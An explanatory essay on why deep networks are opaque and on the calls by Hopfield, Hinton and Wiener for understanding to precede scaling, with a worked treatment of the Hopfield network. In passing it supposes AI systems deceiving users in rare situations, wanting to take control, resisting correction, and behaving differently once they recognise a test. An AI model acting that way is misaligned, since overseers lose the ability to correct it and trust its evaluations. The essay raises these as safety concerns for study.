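# Why Hopfield and other pioneers asked for a science of deep learning before further scaling

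## How deep networks are made and what it would mean to understand them

Deep learning is the method behind chatbots, image generators and most other systems that people now call artificial intelligence. Developers start with an artificial neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. A computer adjusts those numbers until the function makes few errors on a collection of examples. "Deep" refers to the function's many layers of calculation. The resulting networks can write software and describe photographs, but the people who build them cannot explain in any detail how the networks do it.

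Two founders of the field, John Hopfield of Princeton University and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024), honoured them "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". Hopfield invented a network that stores patterns and restores them from damaged copies, and Hinton built on it to make a network that picks out the characteristic features of its examples. After the award, Hopfield said he was unnerved by AI systems whose workings and limits nobody understands.

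### Neurons, layers and parameters

An artificial neuron is a small calculation. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function called the activation function. For example, a neuron might have inputs 1 and 0.5, weights 0.8 and −0.4, and a bias of 0.1. The sum is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7. One common activation function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the output is 0.7. If the second weight were −2, the sum would be −0.1 and the output would be zero.

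A layer is a group of neurons that work side by side, and its outputs are the inputs to the next layer. In a network that labels pictures, the first layer receives the brightness of the pixels and the last produces a score for each possible label. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters. Engineers choose the architecture, meaning the number of neurons, their arrangement and the activation function. Stein and Raidl (2026) explain in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that an architecture defines a family of possible functions, and the parameters pick out one of them. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore do entirely different things.

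Without the activation function, any number of layers would be equivalent to one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. The activation function also makes networks hard to understand, because what a weight does depends on what the rest of the network is doing at that moment. In the neuron above, a small change to the first weight alters the output when the sum is positive but has no effect when the sum is well below zero.

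### One step of training

Training starts from random parameters, so the first outputs are useless. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks' physics roots* (2024) gives the example of a network that receives a picture of a rabbit and labels it a turtle. The network may have trillions of connections, and any of them might need to change. To find out which ones and by how much, engineers define a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the right answer. Gradient descent then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

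The smallest possible network shows the arithmetic. It has one weight, *w*, and multiplies its input by it. The only training example has an input of 2 and a correct answer of 6. Start with *w* = 1. The output is 2, which misses by 4, and if the loss is the square of the miss, the loss is 16. Calculus gives the slope of the loss at this point: −2 × 2 × 4 = −16. The minus sign means that raising *w* lowers the loss. Now multiply the slope by a step size, the learning rate, here 0.05, and subtract the result from the weight:

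new *w* = 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8

The output becomes 3.6 and the loss drops from 16 to 5.76. More steps bring *w* close to 3, the right answer for this example. With a learning rate of 0.3, the same step would have overshot, raising *w* to 5.8 and the loss to about 31.

A full network follows the same rule, which Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write as

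θ(*t*+1) = θ(*t*) − η∇L(θ(*t*))

Here θ is the list of all the parameters, *t* counts the steps, η is the learning rate, L is the loss and ∇L is the list of slopes, one for each parameter. Backpropagation, an algorithm Hinton worked on with the cognitive scientist David Rumelhart, computes all the slopes together by applying the chain rule of calculus repeatedly. For a language model, the examples are passages of text. The network assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is high when it gave the actual next token a low probability.

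Engineers then test the network on data they kept out of the training set. Good results are evidence of generalization, the ability to perform well on new examples, and are usually enough for the network to go into use. If the results are poor, the engineers change the learning rate, the architecture or some other setting and train again. They can do all of this without knowing how the network does its task.

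### Why nobody writes the rules

Programmers used to build such abilities by hand. IBM's Watson, the computer that beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, used explicit rules that its engineers wrote for processing language, retrieving information and reasoning. It was not a neural network. In deep learning, programmers write only the training procedure. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states that the company's researchers design the rules of training and that the specific behaviours emerge from training.

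The training procedure can be very short. In *microgpt*, Karpathy fits everything needed to train and run a small language model into 200 lines of Python, and he regards all that larger systems add as a matter of efficiency. The trained model, however, can be very large. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The company put all of them online on July 27, 2026, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, so anyone with enough storage can download and inspect them. Reading one parameter a second would take nearly 89,000 years. A computer can go through the file quickly, but the main obstacle is that the file contains numbers such as 0.0137, and no line in it amounts to "if the ears are long, answer rabbit". Whatever rule the network follows is spread over a great many weights, none of which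 means anything alone.

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) doubt that a trained network's parameters can be reduced to a few readable rules, for reasons that have more to do with the tasks than the networks. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Go has no such list of rules. People have long tried to distil the game into books, but however many rules a player learns, the ones left out still matter. Recognizing objects is similar. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. These facts don't follow from any principle, so a system that learns them has to store each one. In 2019, researchers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below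 about 100,000 parameters, and nobody could understand the smaller networks either.

The argument shows that a complete account of what a large network has learned would be very long. It is weaker on how the network uses what it has learned. An encyclopedia is also long, but one sentence can explain how to find an entry. Lillicrap and Kording allow that researchers may one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks, but they set a demanding test for it. Programmers would have to be able to use the language to write a strong Go player directly, without training a network.

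### Scaling

Scaling means training with more computation, data and parameters to get a more capable system. In *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. The largest training run of known size in Epoch AI's records, for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

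Data and parameters have grown as well. Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025). By the estimate in Physics Today, a literate 20-year-old has read and heard only a few hundred million words. Kimi K2 had one trillion parameters. Its successor, a year later, has nearly three times as many, but uses only 104 billion of them to process each token.

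Engineers can enlarge a network without being able to explain it, because the update rule is the same for one weight and for a trillion. Scaling still takes effort. The Kimi K2 team had to modify the update procedure to keep training stable, and Moonshot AI attributes a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency between the two models to changes in architecture, data and training. Engineers learn a great deal as they scale, but mostly about what works. Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic about theory, concede that the field found its training methods largely by trial and error and that theory plays little role in daily practice.

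### Three meanings of "understanding"

A person who complains that nobody understands deep networks could have any of three unanswered questions in mind. The training question is why the procedure arrives at this network, when other parameter settings would fit the examples equally well, and why the network works on new examples. The mechanism question is what steps the trained network goes through between receiving the photograph and producing the word "rabbit". The prediction question is what the network will do in a given situation, including situations that nobody has tried.

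A person can have one of these without the others. The owner of an old dog can confidently predict that it will bark at the postman and hide from the vacuum cleaner. But the owner knows nothing about the nerve cells that produce the barking, and can't explain why this dog came to fear the vacuum cleaner while its sister, raised in the same kitchen, did not. The owner's predictions rest on years of watching the dog, so they are much less useful in a new situation, such as the first time a visiting toddler reaches into the food bowl.

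People who use or test a chatbot are largely in the owner's position. They have seen many of its answers and can often guess the next one. Held-out test data give developers the same sort of knowledge more systematically, but that knowledge is also less reliable when circumstances differ from those in the test.

It is also possible to understand a mechanism without being able to predict its outcome. Stein and Raidl describe a ball on the peak of a gable roof. Gravity and the shape of the roof account for everything the ball does, yet nobody can say which way it will roll, because a displacement too small to notice decides the direction. They believe that training is similar in some respects. Different random starting weights can lead to different networks, and so can changes in the training data. Training also involves feedback, because each step changes the network and with it the slopes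 that determine the next step. This happens even in the one-weight example, where the slope was −16 before the first step and −9.6 after it.

Stein and Raidl call the gap in knowledge about training "learning opacity". They distinguish it from "prediction opacity", which, despite its name, is a gap in knowledge about mechanism, namely which patterns in the world a trained network has encoded. Separate groups of researchers work on the two. Simon and colleagues want a physics-like theory of training, which they propose to call learning mechanics. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse engineer the trained network into its working parts. Stein and Raidl argue that progress on understanding training would probably help with mechanism too, since the trained network is a direct product of training.

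Researchers disagree about how much we can learn about training. Having the code is clearly not enough to understand it. Lillicrap and Kording are right that students can grasp the few pages of instructions that train a network, but the people who wrote those instructions are still surprised by some results, such as networks that begin to do well on new examples only long after they have fitted the old ones. Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible, because removing the sensitivity and the feedback would fundamentally change how these systems learn. Simon and colleagues see the same complexity but are more hopeful. The theory they hope for would predict broad averages rather than individual weights, and experimenters can record every weight, slope and loss value during training, which is more than most sciences can measure in what they study.

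These positions are closer than they look, because a system's overall behavior can be predictable even when its details are not. We can predict that a ball balanced on the ridge of a roof will roll off without knowing which side it will roll down. Physicists treat a gas this way, ignoring the individual atoms and working with temperature and pressure. Lillicrap and Kording distrust the comparison when neuroscientists apply it to brains, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable, while each brain cell may be unique, with a memory that goes back to the animal's birth. Their doubt also applies to trained networks, whose weights hold details of their training data. A theory of averages might well let us predict a network's overall error rate. It is far less clear that it would let us predict that the network will deceive a user in some rare situation, and that kind of prediction matters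 more for safety.

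## What Hopfield and others asked for

Hopfield worried that a large network might show behaviour of this kind, which nobody has seen yet and nobody could work out from the network's parts. He spoke about it twice on October 8, 2024, the day the Academy announced the prize. He was 91 and staying in Selborne, a village in the south of England, where Adam Smith of the Nobel Prize website telephoned him for the interview *John J. Hopfield* (2024). He also joined a press conference at Princeton by video and answered questions that reporters had sent in beforehand. He gave these answers aloud while, as he told Smith, "still somewhat in shock", and each news report quotes different parts of them.

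### The argument in steps

When Smith asked whether he shared Hinton's fears about machine learning, Hopfield said he did. He said people always worry when things look very powerful and they don't understand why, "which is to say you don't understand how to control them", or whether control is an issue, or what their potential is. He wanted to know how "the microscopic physics gives rise to the interesting properties of the larger system", and was not satisfied to hear that the systems work if you go deeply enough into the mathematics.

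At the press conference he gave his reasons. Put in order, they amount to this:

1. A system of many interacting parts has collective properties, which no part has on its own.
2. If the system is large and complex enough, nobody can guess those properties by looking at the parts.
3. One of the properties that nobody foresaw may be harmful, and it may stay hidden.
4. Modern AI systems are large and complex in this way, and nobody understands well how they function.
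5. So nobody knows the limits of the technology, meaning how far someone could drive it.

Hopfield concluded that understanding is "an essential need of the field".

In ordinary physics, interacting parts have collective properties. Bialek (2024), in *Moving boundaries*, gives the rigidity of solids and the polarization of magnets as examples of what Hopfield had in mind. If you push one end of a steel ruler, the other end moves too because the atoms hold one another in place, though a single atom is neither rigid nor floppy. Hopfield's own example, in the telephone interview, was the weather. People who want to know what a storm is don't go back to the collisions of nitrogen molecules.

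The second premise is less clear. Gilpin (2024), in *PU’s John Hopfield Wins Nobel in Physics*, quotes Hopfield as saying that a rich enough system can behave in ways "you can't possibly intuit" from the particles that went into it. He probably meant that intuition fails and people need mathematics or experiments instead. If no theory could ever derive such behavior, there would be little point in asking for one. Mathematics did work for the network he published in 1982, which won him the prize.

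The third premise comes from a report by the news agency AFP, reproduced in CGTN's *Nobel-winning physicist 'unnerved' by AI technology he helped create* (2024). Hopfield said that you don't know whether the collective properties you began with are the ones you get "with all the interactions present", so you can't tell whether "some spontaneous but unwanted thing is lying hidden in the works". He seems to have meant that knowledge of a simple version of a system does not automatically carry over to the full version. This is as close as he came that day to talking about scaling. By his reasoning, an engineer who studies a small network and then builds one a hundred times larger has to find out again what the network does, because the larger one has many more interactions.

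Hopfield claimed that a harmful property may exist, but he did not predict disaster or estimate how likely the property is. Many medicines may also have unknown harmful properties. Doctors relied on experience to prescribe aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. Hopfield would probably distinguish AI from medicines by its power. A bad drug harms the patients who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it, whereas he expected AI systems to develop abilities beyond anything people can now imagine.

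Hopfield also went too far in equating a lack of understanding with a lack of control. A dog's owner can usually control the dog without knowing any neuroscience, though that control, like the owner's predictions, depends on experience. His remark that people don't even know whether control is an issue is easier to defend, because nobody has experience of what these systems would do in conditions that haven't come up.

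### What Hopfield counts as an explanation

Hopfield's earlier work gives a good idea of the standard of "understanding" he had in mind. He told Smith that in a good physics problem the collective behaviour is more robust than the "little bits and pieces", and that the hard part is finding the right level at which to ask the question.

Hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, has thousands of atoms. Bialek describes one of Hopfield's models of it, in which one spring connects the iron atom to the flat chemical group that holds it and a second spring represents the rest of the protein. The model leaves out nearly everything a chemist knows about the molecule, but it still gave numerical predictions of how hemoglobin absorbs light and how the absorption shifts when the protein changes state. Such an explanation is far shorter than a full description of the system.

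Another case shows why he would insist on numbers. Cells make about one error in every 100 million letters of DNA they copy. Most people would explain this accuracy by base pairing, in which the chemical letter A fits T and C fits G. But if the copying reactions came to equilibrium, the energy difference between right and wrong pairs would let through about one error in 10,000. In 1974 Hopfield proposed that cells close this gap by using energy for a further round of error correction, which he called kinetic proofreading. Without calculating, nobody could have noticed that the familiar explanation was off by a factor of 10,000. By the same standard, saying that a chatbot "picks up patterns from its data" explains little, because nobody can calculate anything from it.

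### Ice-nine

Hopfield illustrated a hidden property with ice-nine, an artificial crystal in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* (1963). Ice-nine, developed to help soldiers cope with mud, is a form of ice that stays solid at ordinary temperatures and makes any water it touches freeze in the same form. It reaches the sea by accident, the world's oceans freeze, and civilization collapses.

The example fits the premises closely. Ice-nine consists of ordinary water molecules, so a chemist who examined one molecule would find nothing wrong. The danger comes from how the molecules stack. The crystal also does the job people wanted, so a test on a bucket of mud would count as a success. But the test would not reveal that the freezing has no natural stopping point, which is what Hopfield meant by not knowing the limits. Vonnegut made the crystal up, so it is no evidence that any real AI system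 has such a property.

Another of Hopfield's worries had less to do with ignorance. Tomlinson (2024), in *John Hopfield Wins Nobel in Physics for Work on Artificial Neural Networks*, reports that he brought up George Orwell's *1984* and said he was "worried about a world of control". He feared anything that is faster and bigger than people and asks whether they can live with it in peace. AFP's version of this quotation omits the words "and I can also run you", which are about control. A theory of deep learning would not protect against the kind of control in Orwell's novel, where the government understands perfectly well the machines it uses to watch and control its citizens.

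### What others attribute to him

AFP wrote that both laureates wanted people to better understand how deep-learning systems work internally, so that the systems would not get out of control. This is AFP's paraphrase, and it is neater than any of the quotations. Hopfield said that he would strongly advocate understanding, and that he thought Hinton would too. He did not say how much understanding would be enough, or ask companies to stop training larger systems until they had it.

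The request to stop comes from an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published and Hopfield signed in March 2023. Aguirre (2024), who directs the institute, describes the letter in *FLI Statement on Nobel Prize Winners* as a call to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers could build and deploy them safely and securely. In his summary, the condition for resuming is safety, which a developer might try to demonstrate by testing alone. People who credit Hopfield with the view that science must come before scaling are combining the letter with what he said nineteen months later, on the day of the prize. The combination is reasonable, but he did not make it himself that day.

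Hopfield's comparison with gene editing is also second-hand. According to Princeton University's *Princeton’s John Hopfield receives Nobel Prize in physics* (2024), he said that AI is now where gene editing was a few decades ago, when he and other scientists worked on ethical limits for it. If the paraphrase is accurate, he meant that scientists can agree on limits while a technology is still young, which is a point about rules as much as about knowledge.

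AFP does quote him directly on a broader version of the comparison. He had watched the rise of biological engineering and nuclear physics, and was used to technologies with "capabilities in both directions". Nuclear physics is an awkward case for his argument. In *A Framework to Understand the World*, an interview with Kihiczak later that month, he recalled that nuclear weapons worried everyone when he was a student at Swarthmore College in the early 1950s. Today, he told her, people understand the physics of the weapons, and the problem is "much more of a political issue". He was not talking about AI, but if people can understand a technology thoroughly and still be in danger from it, understanding is at most one of the things that control requires.

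### Hinton's request

Hopfield was right to say only that he *thought* Hinton agreed. In his own interview with Smith that day, *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), Hinton said everybody knows that the remedy for climate change is to stop burning carbon, but with AI, researchers have much less idea of what will happen or what to do about it. He wanted a great deal of research on how people can keep control of AI, and he thought they had only a few years to find out whether this is possible. He said governments should force the big companies to spend much more on safety research.

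Smith asked about the Asilomar conferences, where biologists discussed the dangers of their new techniques. Hinton called them a good model but expected AI to be harder because it has many more practical uses. Hopfield also drew a parallel with biology that day, but Hinton was more specific about who should do the work. University of Toronto's *In his words* (2024) records that he wanted many of the best young researchers to work on safety and governments to make large companies supply the computing facilities.

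Hinton's reason for alarm was also different. He expects people to build systems more intelligent than themselves, and he sees few cases of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. In a December 2024 interview (*Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*), he could think of only one good example, a baby controlling its mother. He said the difference in intelligence there is small, and it took a lot of evolution to give the baby that control.

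A count of examples is weak evidence about machines, because developers choose how to train a network, whereas no baby had a say in how its mother's mind developed. But the exception suggests looking at motives, since the baby gets its way because the mother cares about it. In *Banquet speech*, Hinton (2024) accordingly asked for research on how to keep digital beings from *wanting* to take control. This is a narrower question than Hopfield's, which was about how a large system gets its properties.

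Hinton's argument does rest partly on how little people understand neural networks. In the December interview, he answered the view that people will keep control of AI because they build it. He said that nobody programs the finished network and that "we don't exactly know how it's going to work". Hopfield could have said the same, but Hinton went on to recommend choosing training text more carefully, which requires no theory. He compared training to bringing up a child, where parents have most of their influence through the example they set. Developers train chatbots on all the text they can get, including the diaries of serial killers, and he thought that as unwise as teaching a child to read from them.

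He was also content for researchers to test whether a model discriminates without explaining how it works. They can freeze its weights and measure its behavior, he said, which they can't do with people, because people behave differently when they notice they are being measured. The method is less reliable for a model that can tell a test from ordinary use.

If researchers found a way to train systems that always accepted correction, without anyone knowing why it worked, Hinton would have most of what he asked for, but Hopfield would still be unnerved. Hopfield's comparison to ice-nine shows another difference, because that fictional substance destroys the world without any intelligence, while Hinton's concern is about intelligent systems.

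The word "understanding" is also ambiguous. When Hinton told Smith that he hoped the prize would make him more credible on the subject of understanding, he meant the machines' understanding, not people's understanding of them. In his view, language models "really do understand what they're saying".

### Wiener's argument about time

Hinton said in December that he wished he had worried sooner, and that most people don't think about such a problem until it gets close. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had argued 64 years earlier that people would tend to be late. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the comforting idea that only what people put into a machine can come out of it, so that they can always step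 in and change its course.

His evidence was a program that played checkers. The simplest game-playing machines scored each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move. The learning version periodically stopped playing to review the record of past games and work out which weights would have best matched the wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer. The procedure is distantly related to how neural networks are trained. The programmer still chose the factors, so a reader of the program would know what each weight was for, but the machine's tactics could still be quite unforeseen.

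Wiener granted that people may in principle come to understand the workings of any machine they can make, but he argued that they may do so too late. A fast machine can finish its task long before anyone has worked out how it was doing so, and human criticism of the machine is then useless. He concluded that, to prevent disaster, people's understanding of their machines should in general develop at the same pace as the machines' performance.

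An off switch does not solve the problem, because somebody has to know when to press it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, a nerve disorder in which the muscles work but the patient can't stand up, because no signals come back about where the limbs are. He also imagined a machine running a bottle factory for maximum output. The owner may be bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsellable bottles, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

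The factory owner lacked timely information about the results and had given the machine a poor target, even though anyone could explain how the factory makes bottles. Wiener therefore also recommended that when a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to step in, people should be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. He was also thinking of war. A machine that learned strategy from war games could win on points and sacrifice the country if the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted.

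The argument is strongest for fast actions that nobody can undo. If a chatbot drafts a letter and a person reads it before sending it, understanding of the chatbot can lag far behind its abilities without much harm. A system that runs overnight on a company's computers with nobody watching is much closer to what Hopfield feared.

Wiener's standard is also relative. It depends on the gap between what machines can do and what people understand about them, which people can narrow by speeding up the science or slowing the machines' development. Hopfield's premises imply that people should know more, whatever the pace of development. Wiener's 1960 paper therefore supports the view that understanding should come before further scaling better than Hopfield's remarks do. Wiener did not propose a halt, but he rejected the assumption that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better.

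### What each wanted, from whom and by when

The three men agreed that people were building machines faster than they were learning to manage them. They differed on what was missing and how soon it was needed, and none of them said how to tell when there was enough of it. The 2023 letter was more definite about timing, since its proposed pause applied to any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Hopfield signed the letter, as did Yoshua Bengio, one of the close colleagues Hinton thanked for developing the field.

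| | What people need to find out | Who should do it | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1960 | How a machine reaches its results, and whether its purpose is the one people really want | The people who design and operate the machine | At the pace of the machine's performance, and before it does anything irrevocable |
| Hopfield, October 2024 | How the parts of a system produce the properties of the whole, including unwanted ones | The field in general, with help from physics, chemistry and biology | He gave no date |
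| Hinton, October to December 2024 | Whether people can control systems more intelligent than themselves, and how to keep such systems from wanting control | Many of the best young researchers, with computing that governments force large companies to supply | Within a few years |

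## The Hopfield network, a system whose collective behaviour can be calculated

Hopfield's complaint about modern AI is easier to judge by comparing modern AI with a network that people understand. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) described an artificial memory made of simple units. Physicists have since worked out what it does, where it fails and how much it can store.

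Hopfield wanted a memory that finds a stored item from part of its content, rather than by its address as an ordinary computer does. His example was the reference "H. A. Kramers & G. H. Wannier Phys. Rev. 60, 252 (1941)". The fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" should be enough to retrieve the whole reference, and an ideal memory would retrieve it even if "Wannier" were misspelled "Vannier".

Others had built such memories before Hopfield. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) lists several researchers who had worked on similar networks by the early 1970s. Hopfield's contribution was to treat recall as a physical process, like a ball rolling downhill, so that the mathematics of magnets applied to it.

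### The units and the rules

The network has N units, each with the value +1 or −1. (Hopfield used 1 and 0, but +1 and −1 make the arithmetic shorter.) Every unit connects to every other unit, and the connection between units i and j has weight wᵢⱼ. The weights are symmetric, so wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ, and no unit connects to itself. The network has no layers, and each unit's value is an input to all the others.

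To store a pattern, write it as a list of values ξᵢ, each +1 or −1, and set

wᵢⱼ = ξᵢξⱼ

The weight between two units is +1 if they have the same value in the pattern and −1 if they differ. When the network stores several patterns, each weight is the sum of these values over all the patterns. This is a Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that nerve cells strengthen their connection when they are active together. The rule replaces training with a calculation that uses no loss or gradient descent, and anyone can explain why each weight has its value.

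To recall a pattern, set the units to a damaged version of it and then update them one at a time, in random order. Each update adds up the unit's input from the others:

hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ

Here sⱼ is the current value of unit j. The unit being updated becomes +1 if its input is positive, becomes −1 if the input is negative, and keeps its value if the input is zero. When no unit changes any more, the units' values are the answer.

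### Why the energy never rises

Hopfield gave every state of the network a number, which he called its energy because the formula is the one physicists use for certain magnets:

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

The sum runs over all i and j that differ, so it counts each pair twice, and the ½ corrects for that. The energy is low when units joined by a positive weight have the same value and units joined by a negative weight have opposite values.

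No update can raise this number. Suppose an update changes unit i from sᵢ to −sᵢ. The terms that don't contain unit i stay as they were. Because the weights are symmetric, the terms that do contain it add up to −sᵢhᵢ, and the flip turns this into +sᵢhᵢ. The energy therefore changes by

ΔE = 2sᵢhᵢ

A unit flips only when its value and its input have opposite signs, so each flip lowers the network's energy. The network has a finite number of states and can't return to an earlier one without raising its energy, so it must eventually stop changing.

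The proof takes a few lines and covers networks of any size, but it needs all three of the conditions above:

- Symmetric weights. Suppose unit 1 always takes the value of unit 2, while unit 2 always takes the opposite of unit 1. They will chase each other forever.
- No connection from a unit to itself. A single unit with a negative connection to itself would flip at every update.
- Updates one at a time. Take two units with a weight of +1 between them and the values +1 and −1. If both update at once, they swap values, and at the next step they swap back.

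Real nerve cells don't have symmetric connections, so Hopfield also tried networks of 30 units with random, asymmetric weights. The proof no longer held, and a few runs entered a simple cycle or wandered chaotically near one state. But most still ended in a stable state, which fits his view that a good collective property doesn't depend on the details.

### Repairing a pattern of four units

If a Hopfield network stores only the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1), the weights between units 1 and 2 and between units 3 and 4 are both +1. The other four weights are −1.

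Now damage the pattern by flipping the second unit, which gives (+1, −1, −1, −1). Three of the six pairs agree with their weights and three do not, so the energy is 0. The input to the second unit is

h₂ = (+1)(+1) + (−1)(−1) + (−1)(−1) = 3

The input is positive and the unit is −1, so it flips back to +1. The formula gives an energy change of 2 × (−1) × 3 = −6, and the repaired pattern does have an energy of −6, since all six pairs now agree with their weights. The result is the same if another unit is updated first. The inputs to units 1, 3 and 4 are +1, −1 and −1, which match their current values, so these units don't change before the second unit's turn.

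No single weight contains the pattern. The weight between units 1 and 2, for example, would also be +1 if the pattern began with (−1, −1). The combined input from three other units corrects the damaged one.

### Stable states that nobody stored

The energy formula multiplies values in pairs, so reversing every unit leaves the energy unchanged. The reversed pattern (−1, −1, +1, +1) therefore also has an energy of −6 and is just as stable as the one we stored. If damage flips three of the four units in the stored pattern, the network flips the fourth as well and settles into the reversed pattern. If damage flips two, the result depends on which unit updates first.

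A reversal is easy to foresee and to recognize, but mixtures are less obvious. Store three random patterns, a, b and c, in a large network, and set each unit by majority vote:

sᵢ = the sign of (aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ)

The mixture differs from pattern a only where b and c both disagree with a, which happens at about a quarter of the units. It therefore matches each of the three patterns at about three quarters of the units. All three then contribute equally to each unit's input, and the sum has the same sign as the majority vote, so no unit flips. If the patterns were black-and-white portraits, the network could settle on a composite face that was not one of the stored portraits.

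These mixtures can greatly outnumber the memories. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated that three-pattern mixtures are stable when there are fewer than about 0.03 patterns per unit. With 20 patterns in 1,000 units, there are 1,140 ways to choose three patterns and eight ways to reverse some, all or none of them, which gives 9,120 mixtures. The mixtures have higher energy than the memories, and how often the network ends in one depends on where it starts. In Hopfield's simulations with 30 units, five stored patterns and random starts, about 85% of the runs ended in a stored pattern or its reversal. Another 5% ended very close to one, and 10% ended in stable states "of no obvious meaning".

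Hopfield did not mention mixtures in 2024, but they show how a system can have a hidden, unwanted property. The storage rule uses only the patterns we want. Someone who tests the network by slightly damaging each pattern and checking that the network restores it will find nothing wrong, because the mixtures are too far from those starting points.

The theory also gives a way to remove the mixtures, which is to add noise. The computer sometimes sets a unit against its input, and does so more often when the input is weak. Physicists measure this noise as a temperature. In *Spin-glass models of neural networks* (1985), the same three physicists studied a very large network with a fixed number of patterns and found that the mixtures are stable only below 0.46 times the temperature at which memory disappears altogether. At 0.5 times that temperature, the mixtures are gone, but the units still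 match a stored pattern about 98% of the time. It is counterintuitive that adding errors can make a memory more reliable, and the right amount would be very hard to guess without a calculation.

### A limit known in advance

All patterns are stored in the same weights, so they interfere with one another. When a network of 1,000 units is in one of its stored patterns, that pattern contributes about 1,000 to each unit's input, pushing the unit toward its correct state. Every other pattern contributes a random amount, typically about 32 in either direction. These amounts partly cancel, so with 100 patterns they typically add up to about 316 and rarely exceed 1,000 in the wrong direction. With 138 patterns the typical total is about 371, and three or four units in 1,000 would be wrong by this estimate.

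That estimate is too low because it ignores feedback. Each wrong unit sends a wrong value to all the others, which makes the interference worse and can flip more units. Amit and colleagues took this into account with methods that physicists had developed for spin glasses, magnetic materials in which the forces between atoms conflict at random. In their equations, the feedback settles down with few errors as long as there are fewer than about 0.138 patterns per unit. Above that number, the equations have no solution in which the network stays close to a stored pattern.

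For 1,000 units, the equations give these averages:

| Patterns stored | Wrong units in each recalled pattern |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.004 |
| 72 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1 |
| 138 | about 15 |
| 150 | recall fails |

At 150 patterns, the network loses all of them, not just the last twelve. An engineer testing the network while adding patterns would see one wrong unit in a thousand at 100 patterns and might reasonably expect two or three at 150. The calculation gives the number of patterns at which the network fails before anyone builds it. Hopfield said he was unnerved because he knew of no such limits for modern AI.

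He had estimated this limit from simulations with 100 units. The network almost always recalled five patterns exactly. With 15 patterns, about half drifted to states with fewer than five errors, and the rest ended up somewhere quite different. His estimate was 0.15 patterns per unit, or 150 patterns for 1,000 units. Other researchers had calculated a limit of N/(2 ln N), which is 72 for 1,000 units. Amit and colleagues showed that both could be right, since the lower limit applies if every unit must be correct and the higher one if a few errors are acceptable.

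The figure of 0.138 is exact only for infinitely large networks, and in a network of 1,000 units the failure would be a little less sudden. It also depends on using Hebb's rule to store random, unrelated patterns. As Dehghani explains, other storage rules can reach one pattern per unit, and patterns with some structure give different limits. Hopfield stored eight patterns in 100 units and made two of them similar. The network usually kept both when they differed at 30 units, but they often merged into one when they differed at only 10.

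Hopfield discovered by simulation that even this network had a surprising ability nobody had designed. It could recognize patterns it could no longer recall. He stored 500 patterns in 100 units, far beyond the limit, and as expected none of them was stable. But he could still usually tell whether a pattern was one of the 500, because more units changed at the start when the pattern was unfamiliar.

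The theory answers all three questions that people ask about deep networks. The storage rule explains where the weights come from, the falling energy explains how recall works, and the capacity limit predicts when recall will fail. But this prediction is an average over the possible sets of stored patterns, so it doesn't identify the unwanted states in a particular network. The number of stable states generally grows exponentially with the number of units. To find out where a given starting point leads, people usually run the network.

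### A sharper energy

Hopfield returned to the capacity problem with the physicist Dmitry Krotov in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (2016). The overlap x between the network's state and a stored pattern is the number of units that match minus the number that don't. Apart from a constant, the 1982 energy is −½ times the sum of x² over all the patterns. Krotov and Hopfield replaced x² with a higher power, xⁿ.

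A higher power makes the best match stand out more. In a network of 100 units, a perfect match has an overlap of 100, while a random pattern typically has an overlap of about 10, positive or negative. The perfect match therefore counts 100 times as much as the random pattern with squares, and 1,000 times as much with cubes. Krotov and Hopfield calculated that the number of patterns the network can hold grows as Nⁿ⁻¹, where N is the number of units and n is the power. For 1,000 units and error-free recall, their formula gives 72 patterns with squares and about 24,000 with cubes.

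The extra capacity requires more storage. The 1982 network combines all its patterns in about 500,000 weights. With cubes, weights between pairs of units no longer suffice, and the simplest solution is to store every pattern separately, which takes 24 million numbers for 24,000 patterns of 1,000 units.

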